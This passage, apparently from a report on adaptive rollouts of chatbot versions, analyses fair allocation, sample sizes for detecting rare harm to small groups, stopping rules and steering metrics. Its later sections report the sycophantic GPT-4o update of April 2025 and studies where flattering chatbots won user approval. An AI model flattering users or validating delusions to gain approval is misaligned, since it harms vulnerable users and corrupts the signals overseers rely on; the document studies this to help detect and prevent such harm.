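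In simulations with ten groups, ten arms and a minimum share of 1%, the algorithm stopped after about 170 people on average. It needed 115 without the minimum, and 178 when it spread people almost evenly over the arms. The largest shortfall from the minimum in any group averaged 0.48 percentage points with the constraint and 0.81 without it. We can infer little about a rollout from these results, because 170 people is fewer than two per combination of group and arm, and the reported measures don't include how often the algorithm chose correctly for the smallest groups.

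### Odds based on predicted effects and preferences

In *Incorporating ethics and welfare into randomized experiments*, Narita (2021) builds participants' interests into a design called Experiment-as-Market (EXAM). The design uses each treatment's predicted effect on each person, perhaps from an earlier study, and how much the person wants each treatment. This preference is measured as willingness to pay, though no one actually pays.

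A computer gives every participant the same budget of artificial money and calculates how they would spend it on chances of getting the treatments. The price of a treatment for someone with predicted effect e is

price = αe + β, with α below zero,

so a treatment costs less for people whom it should help more. The computer adjusts α and β until the total demand for each treatment matches the number of places available.

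Suppose 100 people want a treatment equally, there are 50 places, and the predicted benefit is larger for half of the people. Each person has 100 tokens to spend. One solution sets the price of guaranteed treatment at about 133 tokens for the half predicted to benefit more and 400 for the others. The first group can then buy a 75% chance of treatment and the second a 25% chance, which fills 50 places on average.

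The experimenter then mixes these chances with those of a standard randomized trial:

final chance = (1 − q) × market chance + q × standard chance.

The experimenter chooses ε, and q is the smallest value that keeps every assignment probability between ε and 1 − ε. This ensures that some people of every type get each treatment.

Suppose that at the fourth company, people over 65 prefer the old version, everyone else wants the new one equally, and the company can give the new one to half its users. The older users spend nothing on the new version, so the others each get about a 53% chance of receiving it. With ε = 1%, the mixing gives older users a 1% chance. EXAM can therefore lower a harmed group's exposure to the level of a canary while most other users get the new version, which the constraints of Wei and colleagues cannot do.

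Narita proves that no other design with the same number of places and the same ε can make someone better off than under EXAM without making someone else worse off, counting both predicted effects and preferences. In large experiments, participants gain almost nothing by misreporting their preferences. If predictions and preferences are the same for everyone, EXAM reduces to an ordinary randomized trial.

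According to Narita, equal budgets also mean that nobody prefers another person's chances to her own. This follows for people who face the same prices. But in the example with 100 people, those with a 25% chance would rather have 75%, and they can't afford it because the treatment costs them more. EXAM deliberately favors people who should benefit more, and they may not be the worst off.

EXAM still allows unbiased estimates. Assignment is random among people with the same chances of treatment, so the experimenter can compare treated and untreated people within each such set and average the differences, weighted by set size. This improves on a simpler design that Chien and colleagues describe, which gives patients the treatment they prefer and randomizes only those with no preference. In that design, patients who chose counseling after breast cancer surgery, for example, may differ from those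 who did not, which could bias a comparison between them.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. After a week with 1% of older users on the new version, the margin of error for their group would be about 16 points, compared with 3 points under an equal split. Narita finds that EXAM's estimate of the average effect can be either more or less precise than a standard trial's.

Narita tested EXAM on data from an experiment in Kenya that protected natural springs from contamination. The experiment followed about 1,500 households, and child diarrhea fell by about a quarter among those whose springs were protected. On these data, EXAM improved households' predicted welfare substantially compared with a standard trial and gave similar estimates with similar precision. But welfare was calculated from the same predicted effects and estimated preferences that determine who gets the treatment,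 so if those predictions were wrong, the calculated gain would be wrong too.

The main obstacle to using EXAM for a new model version is that the company has no live results from which to predict its effect on older users, and those users cannot have a well-founded preference for a version they have never tried. They might prefer it because its answers sound more confident. In that case, their predicted loss would raise the version's price, but they might still be assigned to it. EXAM is easier to use after a small randomized first stage, when the company has estimates for each group.

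Outcomes alone also don't determine which allocation a group would prefer, because people differ in the risks they accept. Chien and colleagues cite a survey in which older Americans were willing to accept a more than 30% risk of death or severe disability within a year for a treatment that would stop Alzheimer's disease progressing beyond a mild stage. A company that counts only successful conversations would miss such preferences.

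### Who bears the cost of learning

Even if a version works equally well for everyone, one group can end up doing most of the testing. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies experiments in which groups have access to different arms. Suppose free users of a chatbot can get an established version that helps 70% of people, while subscribers can get a better one that helps 80%. Both groups can also get an experimental version that actually helps 65%. Each trial of it lowers the chance of being helped by 5 points for a free user and 15 points for a subscriber. A rule that minimizes total regret will therefore test it on free users.

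Common bandit rules do this without any instruction to treat groups differently. A rule that picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate tries the experimental version on a free user whenever that version's estimate rises above 70%. Each new result makes the estimate more certain and usually lowers it, so it rarely reaches the 80% needed for a trial on a subscriber.

Baek and Farias prove that under any rule with the lowest possible long-run regret, the group whose best available arm is worst incurs as much regret in a shared experiment as it would learning alone. Better-off groups can learn from its results without the regret of exploring themselves.

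Their remedy comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. They define each group's gain as the reduction in its regret compared with running its own experiment. The *Nash solution* maximizes the product of these gains, so every group gains something if all of them can. It is the only solution that satisfies four conditions: no group could gain more without another losing, groups in identical positions gain equally, the units of measurement make no difference, and removing unchosen options does not change the result.

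In one of the paper's examples, the best arm available to group A has an average outcome of 0.5, and the best available to group B has an average of 0.7. Both groups can also use an arm with an average of 0, and outcomes have a variance of 1. The table gives long-run regret as a multiple of log T, where T is the number of people. The last row uses the objective from *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025), which is to minimize the highest regret of any group.

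| Policy | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Nash solution | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Lowest regret for the worst-off group | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

The Nash solution gives group B about a quarter of the trials of the bad arm. In a simulation with 3,000 people, Baek and Farias found that this raised total regret by 4.7%, less than the 10% in the long-run calculation. Their algorithm solves the bargaining problem again after each person, using current estimates, and gives a group an arm that needs testing only if that group has not yet done its share of the trials.

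They also applied the method to data on 5,700 patients who took the blood thinner warfarin, for which the right dose can vary tenfold between patients. Their model had three dose levels and grouped patients by race into three groups. Compared with learning separately, the policy with the lowest total regret reduced regret by 23.7 and 69.2 units in two of the groups but by only 7.6 in the third. The Nash solution raised the third group's reduction to 24.6 and lowered the total reduction by 0.8%. When they grouped patients by age instead, it lowered the total reduction by 6.1%. These figures are long-run calculations from a fitted model, and no patient received a dose under either policy.

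Fairness can reduce the total gain more when groups depend on each other unequally. In random examples where each group had access to about half of the arms, the Nash solution typically reduced the total gain by 7% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. In other examples, one group had access to every arm, and no other group had access to the best one. That group therefore lost more than the others from each test of a bad arm. The Nash solution still assigned it some of the testing, which typically reduced the total gain by between a third and a half.

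Minimizing the worst group's regret protects that group more directly. Blanchard and Goyal's algorithm keeps a list of the arms that might still be best for some group. In each round, it spreads the testing of those arms as widely as it can while capping each group's estimated loss. In the worst case, its result is within a factor of about log² T of the best possible. How much the groups gain from cooperating depends on how many arms they share. They gain nothing if they share none, but if 100 groups share all their arms, the bound on each group's regret falls to about a tenth of what it would be if the group learned alone.

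Both algorithms pool each arm's results across groups, because their basic models assume an arm has the same average outcome in every group. That assumption is false at the fourth company. In the pooled data, the new version would average 71.4% and the old one 70%, so either algorithm would move people over 65 to the version that is worse for them. Baek and Farias also have an algorithm that predicts outcomes from personal features, as in the warfarin study, but it would help these users only if the new version's effect could vary with age in the model.

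## Can a rollout detect harm to a small group in time?

If the fourth company tested people over 65 separately, it would detect its new version's 10-point loss among them within days. Serious harm, such as a chatbot encouraging someone to hurt themselves, is much rarer, so detecting it requires data from far more people, which takes longer to collect in a small group.

### How many people a test needs

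OpenAI has published some of the few available figures on how rare crisis conversations are. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people. These figures measure distress from any cause, not harm caused by the chatbot. It may be helping most of these people, and the rate of harm is presumably lower.

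Suppose a new version raises the rate of some serious outcome in a group from p₁ = 0.15% to p₂ = 0.20%. The number of group members needed on each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The test therefore needs about 110,000 group members on each version. If the group makes up 1% of users and the company enrolls everyone at the same rate, it needs 11 million users per version, and 99% of them add nothing to the estimate for the group. The table covers other increases from the same starting rate. The last column shows the number of group members whom the new version harms during the test.

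| Rate with the new version | Group members per version | Users per version | Extra people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175% | 407,000 | 41 million | 102 |
| 0.20% | 110,000 | 11 million | 55 |
| 0.30% | 16,000 | 1.6 million | 23 |
| 0.60% | 2,900 | 290,000 | 13 |

A slight increase in risk therefore harms more people before the test detects it than a large increase does. The imaginary company with 10,000 new users a day would need six years to enroll 22 million people. ChatGPT has enough users to enroll that many in a week, but OpenAI's tests seem to be smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that its live measurements of bad responses in sensitive conversations have "wide error bars" because such responses are extremely rare and the A/B tests are relatively small. The test suggested, with low statistical confidence, that GPT-5.1 Instant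 handled emotional reliance worse than the previous month's model, and the offline evaluations suggested the same. OpenAI released the model and kept investigating.

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on offline self-harm evaluations, but that OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during live experiments. OpenAI launched the model and promised to look into the discrepancy afterwards. The card gives neither the size of the live experiments nor a margin of error, so readers cannot tell whether the experiments ruled out a serious increase or were too small to detect one.

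More offline testing may not settle such a question. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) consider a safe update and a harmful one that leave identical records before release and can be told apart only by outcomes from real use. Any rule that uses only the pre-release records must treat both updates the same way. If it gives no decision 20% of the time, it will be wrong at least 40% of the time on one of the two.

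Counting harmful replies instead of crises requires more users. Suppose one in twenty people in a suicidal crisis gets a harmful reply, which is 0.0075% of all users. Detecting a rise of a third, as before, takes about 2.2 million users per version. Comparing only people in crisis would take just 3,100 of them per version, but the company would have to enroll about 2.1 million users per version to find that many. This comparison would also miss any harm the new version did by pushing more people into crisis.

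Classification errors further increase the number of group members needed. OpenAI compares its detection of these conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the serious outcomes and wrongly flags 0.5% of everybody else. Most flags are then false alarms, and detecting the rise from 0.15% to 0.20% takes about 510,000 group members per version instead of 110,000. Human review only partly solves this, because the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

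OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that some risks emerge across separate conversations, each of which may look harmless. A company that scores conversations one at a time will miss these cases on both versions of the model.

### Fewer people exposed, a longer wait

An adaptive rule that cuts the group's share on the new version at early signs of harm also slows the test that would confirm the harm. If q is that share and outcomes vary equally on both versions, the number of group members needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), as in the harm-budget calculation. The number exposed to the new version is q times that, which is proportional to 1/(1 − q).

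The table applies this to the rise from 0.15% to 0.20%, for a service that sees 220,000 new members of the group every week.

| Share on the new version | Group members needed | Exposed to the new version | Extra people harmed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 220,000 | 110,000 | 55 | 1 |
| 20% | 344,000 | 69,000 | 34 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 1,160,000 | 58,000 | 29 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 5,560,000 | 56,000 | 28 | 25 |
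| 95% | 1,160,000 | 1,100,000 | 550 | 5.3 |

Cutting the share from 50% to 5% raises the number of group members needed to detect harm 5.3 times, but exposes only about half as many to the new version. If the new version is more harmful, its outcomes also vary more, which adds about an eighth to both figures in the 5% row. Going below 5% barely reduces exposure further, because exposure can never fall below half that of an even split, while the wait keeps growing. In the last row, a rule that follows the average sends 95% of the group to the new version. It takes as long as a 5% share to detect harm and exposes nearly twenty times as many people.

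Using a smaller share helps only if the company is willing to wait. If it must decide after one week, a 5% share cuts the chance of detecting the harm from 80% to about 23%. The company might then launch the version to everyone because the average result looked good, and expose more people in a day than the smaller share had protected.

It also works only if new people keep arriving, and most users of a chatbot come back. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, correct for this in experiments at Meta. They count t days of data as

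t² / (sum of the correlations between all pairs of days, each day with itself included)

days of fresh users. If results on any two days had a correlation of 0.3, two weeks of data would be worth less than three days with new people. A company whose vulnerable users are mostly the same individuals every week therefore cannot make up for a small share by running the test longer.

### When to stop

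A stopping test sets in advance how strong the evidence must be at each check before the company ends the experiment. Pocock's rule requires the same strength at every check, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule requires very strong evidence early and less later. With five evenly spaced checks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, the required differences, in standard errors, are as follows.

| Check | O'Brien–Fleming | Pocock |
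|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 2.41 |

Suppose the fourth company splits its 500 older users equally each day and tests them separately every night. After the first day, Pocock's rule has a 48% chance of stopping the rollout, and O'Brien–Fleming has about a 1% chance. By the second day, O'Brien–Fleming's chance rises to about 54%. Pocock's rule is therefore better at limiting a large, immediate harm, but it misses more small harms at the end. Sequential tests, like confidence sequences, allow checks at any time but need more data to detect an effect of a given size.

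Companies, however, mostly want to stop early to free up space for the next experiment. Under Perini and colleagues' rule, a company calculates each day the chance that the full experiment would end above the launch threshold. It launches the change immediately if that chance is high enough and abandons it if the chance is low enough. On about 2,000 past experiments at Meta, some of which compared identical versions, this rule would have shortened the average test by 43.1%, from 14 days to 8.0. In simulations it took 8.2 days, compared with 9.0 for O'Brien–Fleming and 9.4 for Pocock.

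Saving those days also means the company learns less about small groups. If new users arrived every day, a test 43% shorter would widen each group's margin of error by about a third. The rule also makes no check before the fifth day, which is sensible for measuring a gain but late for catching harm.

Perini and colleagues note that staff often keep an experiment running after the rule says to stop, sometimes to wait for guardrail metrics to settle. If the rule said to abandon the change, the delay gives a useless version more chances to look good. They propose that a software agent enforce the decision, with exceptions only for data-quality checks written down beforehand. But waiting for guardrail metrics before a launch can be the right choice for groups at risk. A company could keep both protections by requiring a minimum amount of data on each named group before an early launch and calculating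 its error rates with that requirement included.

### Finding a harmed group that nobody named

A stopping test applied to everyone rarely detects harm to a small group. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, simulated trials of 2,000 people with one O'Brien–Fleming check halfway. The treatment had no effect on 90% of people and harmed the other 10%. Even when the harm was one standard deviation of the outcome, the check stopped fewer than 20% of the trials, because the average harm across everyone was only a tenth of a standard deviation. By the same formula, a test of the harmed group alone would have stopped more than 99% of these trials, even with only about 100 people.

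The difficulty is knowing whom to test. Adam and colleagues propose a method called CLASH (Causal Latent Analysis for Stopping Heterogeneously), which works it out from the data at each check. It first estimates how the treatment affects people with each person's characteristics, for example with a causal forest, a large collection of decision trees that look for sets of people with different effects. From the estimated effect τ and its standard error s, it gives the person a weight

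w = 1 − Φ((δ − τ)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a bell curve and δ is the smallest harm the experimenter cares about. The weight is roughly the probability that the treatment harms her. With δ = 0.1, someone with an estimated harm of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.98. Someone with an estimated benefit of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1 gets 0.02.

The second step is an ordinary stopping test in which each person counts in proportion to her weight. The estimate behind each person's weight comes from a model trained on other people's outcomes. Otherwise, anyone who had a bad outcome by chance would raise her own weight, and the test would find harm even where there was none.

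Adam and colleagues prove that as the experiment grows, the weights approach 1 for harmed people and 0 for the rest, provided δ is smaller than the smallest real harm. The probability of stopping then approaches 1 if any group is harmed and 0 if none is. The proof gives little indication of how large the experiment must be, so the simulations matter more. In simulated trials of 4,000 people with three checks and a harmed group of 12.5%, CLASH stopped much more often than the pooled test and the competing method SUBTLE, whichever of four stopping tests CLASH used. For large harms it did as well as an "oracle" method that was given the harmed group in advance. When nobody was harmed, it stopped no more often than the other methods.

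They also applied CLASH to a technology company's A/B test of a software update, with 500,000 participants in eight regions and a measure of bad user experience. The update raised the measure by about 47% in Region 1 and by 6 to 11% in three other regions, and lowered it in two. With a check after every 20,000 participants, CLASH stopped the test after 40,000, the same as an oracle that used only Region 1's data. The pooled test stopped after 60,000 and SUBTLE after 80,000.

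That result comes from one ordering of the data. Over 1,000 random reorderings, the oracle stopped after 48,500 people on average, CLASH after 57,200 and the pooled test after 64,420. CLASH therefore typically stopped about 11% earlier than the pooled test, not a third earlier. The harm was also easy to detect with a pooled test, because the update made things worse on average and the four harmed regions held about 60% of users. At the fourth company, where the average improves, a pooled test for harm would hardly ever stop.

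CLASH works less well with few participants or many characteristics. In simulations with 400 participants it still outperformed the pooled test, but with 200 neither method was likely to stop the experiment. It performed well with 100 characteristics but poorly with 500. Adam and colleagues advise selecting the relevant characteristics first when there are that many. For time-to-event outcomes, they did not consider harmed groups smaller than 25% of participants, because no method they tried could detect the harm.

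These tests did not cover anything close to rare harm in a group of 1%. The smallest harmed group in the simulations was 6.25% of participants, and the harms were mostly tenths of a standard deviation, whereas a rise from 0.15% to 0.20% is about 0.013 standard deviations. Even an oracle that knows which group is harmed would need the 110,000 group members per version calculated earlier. CLASH has to find the group itself, and it can approach the oracle's performance but not beat it, so it cannot make up for too little data.

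### Many groups, and groups without a label

Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among twenty groups, because each group tested adds a chance of a false alarm, nearly doubles the number needed per version, from 110,000 to about 210,000. Moving from a common outcome to a rare one raises it much more.

The company may not want such a strict standard, because wrongly pausing a release for one group usually does less damage than letting real harm continue. If the company tests only for harm and accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm in each group, about 40,000 members per version are enough. With twenty unaffected groups, it would get four false alarms on average, so the looser standard makes sense only if an alarm leads to a pause and a second test on new data rather than permanent withdrawal.

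Behera and Payal built a monitor that tracks an update's harm rate in each of a fixed list of groups. It approves the update only if every group's rate is confidently below a limit, and holds it if any group's rate is confidently above. Otherwise it reports the result as undetermined. A group with no data can therefore never pass, whereas a guardrail that requires only "no significant regression" would pass it automatically.

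The monitor often failed to reach a decision. With the limit set at 15%, Behera and Payal tested 18 combinations of how far the true rate was from the limit, how common the affected group was, and whether the company saw all outcomes or half. The monitor reliably separated safe from harmful updates within 20,000 observations in only four of them. Its formula assumes that outcomes vary as much as coin flips, which makes its margins of error much too wide for rare events. A margin of 0.05 percentage points would require about 80 million people in a single group. Monitoring twenty groups would increase the number needed in each by only about 8%. A formula that used the low variance of rare outcomes would need far fewer people.

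Membership of some groups has to be estimated. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company places people in its version for teenagers if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. If a fifth of the people classified as teenagers are adults whom a new version does not harm, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth, and the test needs about one and a half times as many people. The group also omits teenagers whom the system misclassifies as adults.

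A company can recognize other groups only from what people write. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) identified 31,222 conversations with signs of moderate or severe vulnerability, such as abuse, isolation or thoughts of suicide. A company could monitor such users, but it should classify them using conversations from before the test. If a warmer new version leads more people to say they are lonely, the users classified as lonely on the two versions will no longer be comparable, even though the company assigned everyone at random.

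CLASH can use characteristics that predict who is at risk without identifying them exactly. In one simulation, a random half of the people with certain characteristics suffered harm, and CLASH still outperformed the pooled test. But if no recorded characteristic helps predict who is in the group, as may be the case for people with eating disorders, CLASH estimates the same effect for everyone and is no better than the pooled test.

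### Withdrawing the version from one group

Once a test has found harm, the company has to decide which users to stop it for. Adam and colleagues would leave this decision to people. They suggest that a risk of death might justify ending a trial for everyone, while slow loading on some devices might justify ending it only for the affected users.

To stop a rollout for only the group it harms, a company must know which group that is, and early data can be misleading. In the software test, the results after 40,000 people showed harm in Region 6 and a benefit in Region 4, both highly significant. The full data showed no clear effect in Region 6 and a small harm in Region 4. A company that acted on the early results would have protected people in Region 6 instead of those in Region 4. The early estimates were wrong by several times their stated uncertainty, so either the standard errors were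 too small or the first participants differed from later ones.

Partial withdrawal also distorts the estimate of the average effect. Adam and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the company had stopped only in Region 1 after 40,000 people. The average effect in the full data was 0.11 on the scale of their model. The plain average after the partial stop was 0.03, because the worst-affected region supplied little of the data. Weighting each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the data brought the estimate back to 0.10.

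If the fourth company withdrew the new version from people over 65 after the first day of a week-long test, they would make up 0.75% of the data instead of 5%, and the average gain would appear to be 1.9 points instead of 1.4. Counting each older person's result 6.7 times corrects this. The corrected figure estimates the average gain if everyone got the new version. If the company plans to keep older users on the old version, the gain of 2 points for everyone else is more relevant.

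When the company withdraws a version from a group because early results look bad, it usually overestimates the harm. If it withdrew the version whenever the first day's drop among older users was significant on an ordinary test, the measured drop in those cases would average about 12.4 points instead of the true 10. Perini and colleagues describe the same bias in early launches, where it makes gains look too large, and recommend an estimator that accounts for the stopping rule. For a harmed group, the exaggeration rarely changes the decision to stop, but it could discourage the company from later testing a repaired version on that group.

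### What users report

Anyone who uses a version can report a problem, even after the launch, when no comparison group remains. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use such reports to identify harmed groups. The method tests whether each group's share of reports exceeds its share of users by more than a factor β. It updates the test as reports come in and corrects for the number of groups.

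Inferring harm from these reports requires an assumption about how often different groups report it. If a group files at most b times as many reports per harmful event as users in general, its true rate of harm is at least β/b times the average. Suppose Vietnamese writers make up 5% of users and file at least 8.75% of reports, so β = 1.75. If b is no more than 1.25, they suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user. Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of vaccine side effects and on mortgage decisions. They detected groups already known to fare worse, with a fraction of the data originally used to identify them.

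The method can work with little data. If a group makes up 1% of users but files 2% of reports, about 1,000 reports are enough to detect the difference at a single planned check, whereas a test of rare harm needs millions of users. But the method can miss harm to a group that under-reports. If a group suffers twice as much harm as average but reports it half as often, its share of reports will match its share of users. People who write in Vietnamese, for example, might well report less if the complaint form is in English.

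There is still little public data on serious psychological harm from chatbots. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked for individual cases of self-harm linked to conversational AI. After removing duplicates and general stories about the risk, it found one case in 2024 and three in 2025, far too few to compare groups. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 accounts from people who chose to come forward, because no surveillance data existed. It aimed to describe early warning signs and did not try to estimate how common the harms are or determine whether chatbots caused them.

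A company can learn more from reports of harm by collecting them during a randomized test. If half of a group gets each version, harmed users should be about as likely to complain on either one, so the company can compare the number of reports without knowing what share of harm goes unreported. It would need only about 70 reports from the group in total to detect a doubling of harm. The comparison fails if the version changes who complains. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions may harm that person badly and still get fewer complaints than one that questions them.

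## What happens when the measure that steers traffic favours the harmful version?

A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions may get better ratings and fewer complaints. This is a danger in an adaptive rollout because the allocation rule uses a single number, its *steering metric*, to decide which version is ahead. Guardrail metrics can stop a release, but they never count in a version's favour. If the steering metric is user approval and people approve of the version that harms them, the rule will send more people to that version.

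### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had trained it partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

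The new version had looked good in offline evaluations, and the small group of users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response instead, a decision it later called wrong. It had not tested for flattery before launch, and it admitted that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show the problem in enough detail. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, April 28.

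*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how this version won. Engineers had made many candidates, and a handful reached the A/B test. One, known inside the company as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it.

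Neither account gives the number of people HH harmed. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only about four days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions. One of those versions was GG, from late March. It was sycophantic too, but OpenAI returned to it to keep its gains in math, science and coding. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, so if HH and GG harmed vulnerable users equally often, even a test that measured harm perfectly would have shown no difference between them.

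Courts may eventually establish more. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging, among other things, that it used sycophancy to increase engagement and make users dependent. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions.

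### A counterfactual: letting approval steer the traffic

OpenAI ran an ordinary A/B test and has not published the ratings, so the figures here are invented. Suppose it had used Thompson sampling with thumbs-up ratings as the steering metric. HH gets a thumbs-up in 62% of 10,000 ratings, and the old version in 60% of 10,000. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38/10,000 + 0.60 × 0.40/10,000) ≈ 0.0069.

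HH's lead of 0.02 is 2.9 standard errors, so the probability that it really has the higher approval rate is about 99.8%. Thompson sampling would give HH that share of the traffic.

Suppose that 0.15% of conversations with the old version end in serious harm, compared with 0.20% for HH. Over the next million conversations, the adaptive rule would cause about 500 more harmful conversations than staying with the old version. An even split would cause 250 more, and a 1% canary five more. If HH did ten times as much harm, its share would still be 99.8%, because the rule's calculation does not include harm. The Thall–Wathen rule with c = 1/2 would give HH 96% of the traffic. The play-the-winner urn, which hardly adapts, would give it 51%.

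OpenAI's staff reached much the same result without a bandit algorithm, since they gave HH to everyone within two days. They reversed the launch after looking at complaints and other signals from outside the A/B test. An adaptive rule might have kept HH in place, because it would have reversed the launch only if the ratings had fallen.

### Fifteen versions selected for engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of such choices at Meta, where a team set out to make a model more engaging. The model plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards. It tested each of the later eight against the current version for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm.

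The team measured *breadth*, the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters, and *depth*, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. The table gives the change in each, with approximate 95% margins of error.

| Version | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 |
| 9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 |
| 10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 |
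| 11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 |
| 12 | +0.1 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 |
| 13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 |
| 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 |
| 15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight changes as improvements, but only six have positive estimates on both measures, and only four are statistically significant on both. Still, if every change had lasted and compounded, these small effects would have increased breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%.

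Depth can also rise when a product gets worse. Suppose half the users send two messages a week and half send 20, for an average of 11. If a new version drives all the light users away, depth rises to 20 even though total messages fall. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

Every version had to pass automated safety checks and a review by red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behavior, but the paper does not give the results. Alongside engagement, it tracks measures including wrongful refusals, which fell from 19.6% to 14.6% on internal test conversations, and violations of a character's instructions, which fell from 26.6% to 5.8% by version 8. Replies with a positive sentiment rose from 47% to 63% over the same period, and preachy replies became less common. These measures can detect a stubborn or tedious chatbot, but not whether a lonely user is better off. A model that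 flattered people more would probably score better on both sentiment and preachiness.

The twelfth version shows why a second measure is useful. Meta trains its chatbot with a *reward model*, which predicts which replies people will prefer. On user conversations, the reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but engagement depth fell in the live test. Because the team also measured engagement directly, it could see that the prediction had failed. It now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Similarly, the team would need a measure of users' welfare to find out that engagement had stopped tracking it, and the paper reports none.

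The team decided not to train the chatbot directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings, and used them only to help select training examples. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often gave none after a useful clarifying question. Nie and colleagues compare this with ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. But the team still judged each new version by engagement.

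### When approval stands in for benefit

Approval is a reasonable guide to benefit when a programmer keeps a suggested line of code, because the programmer has often seen it work. It is less reliable for a confident answer about a rash, which people usually rate before finding out whether it was right.

Persson and colleagues state the condition that approval would have to meet. Their theory of simulated users applies to any surrogate outcome, including a rating. Let S be the surrogate, Y the real outcome, W the version a person used and X what the company knows about that person. The surrogacy condition is

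Y ⊥ W | X, S,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Once the company knows a person's characteristics and rating, knowing which version she used must add nothing to its prediction of whether she benefited. Flattery breaks this condition. A thumbs-up for HH might mean that it praised someone's business plan, while a thumbs-up for a franker version might mean that it found the flaw.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. People with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and felt better afterwards, but they were less satisfied with their social lives outside the chat (5.51 compared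 with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. An allocation rule based on helpfulness ratings or users' choices would therefore have selected the sycophantic chatbot. However, the loss of satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered it only as an exploratory measure. They found no clear change in the time people spent with others.

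*Who's in Charge?* found a similar pattern in ratings from real use. Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. This finding concerns potential rather than actual harm, and users who leave ratings may not be typical. Validation can also do good. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzes users' posts about ChatGPT. Some people credit validation with improving their mental health, while others warn that it can make users feel justified in cutting off relationships.

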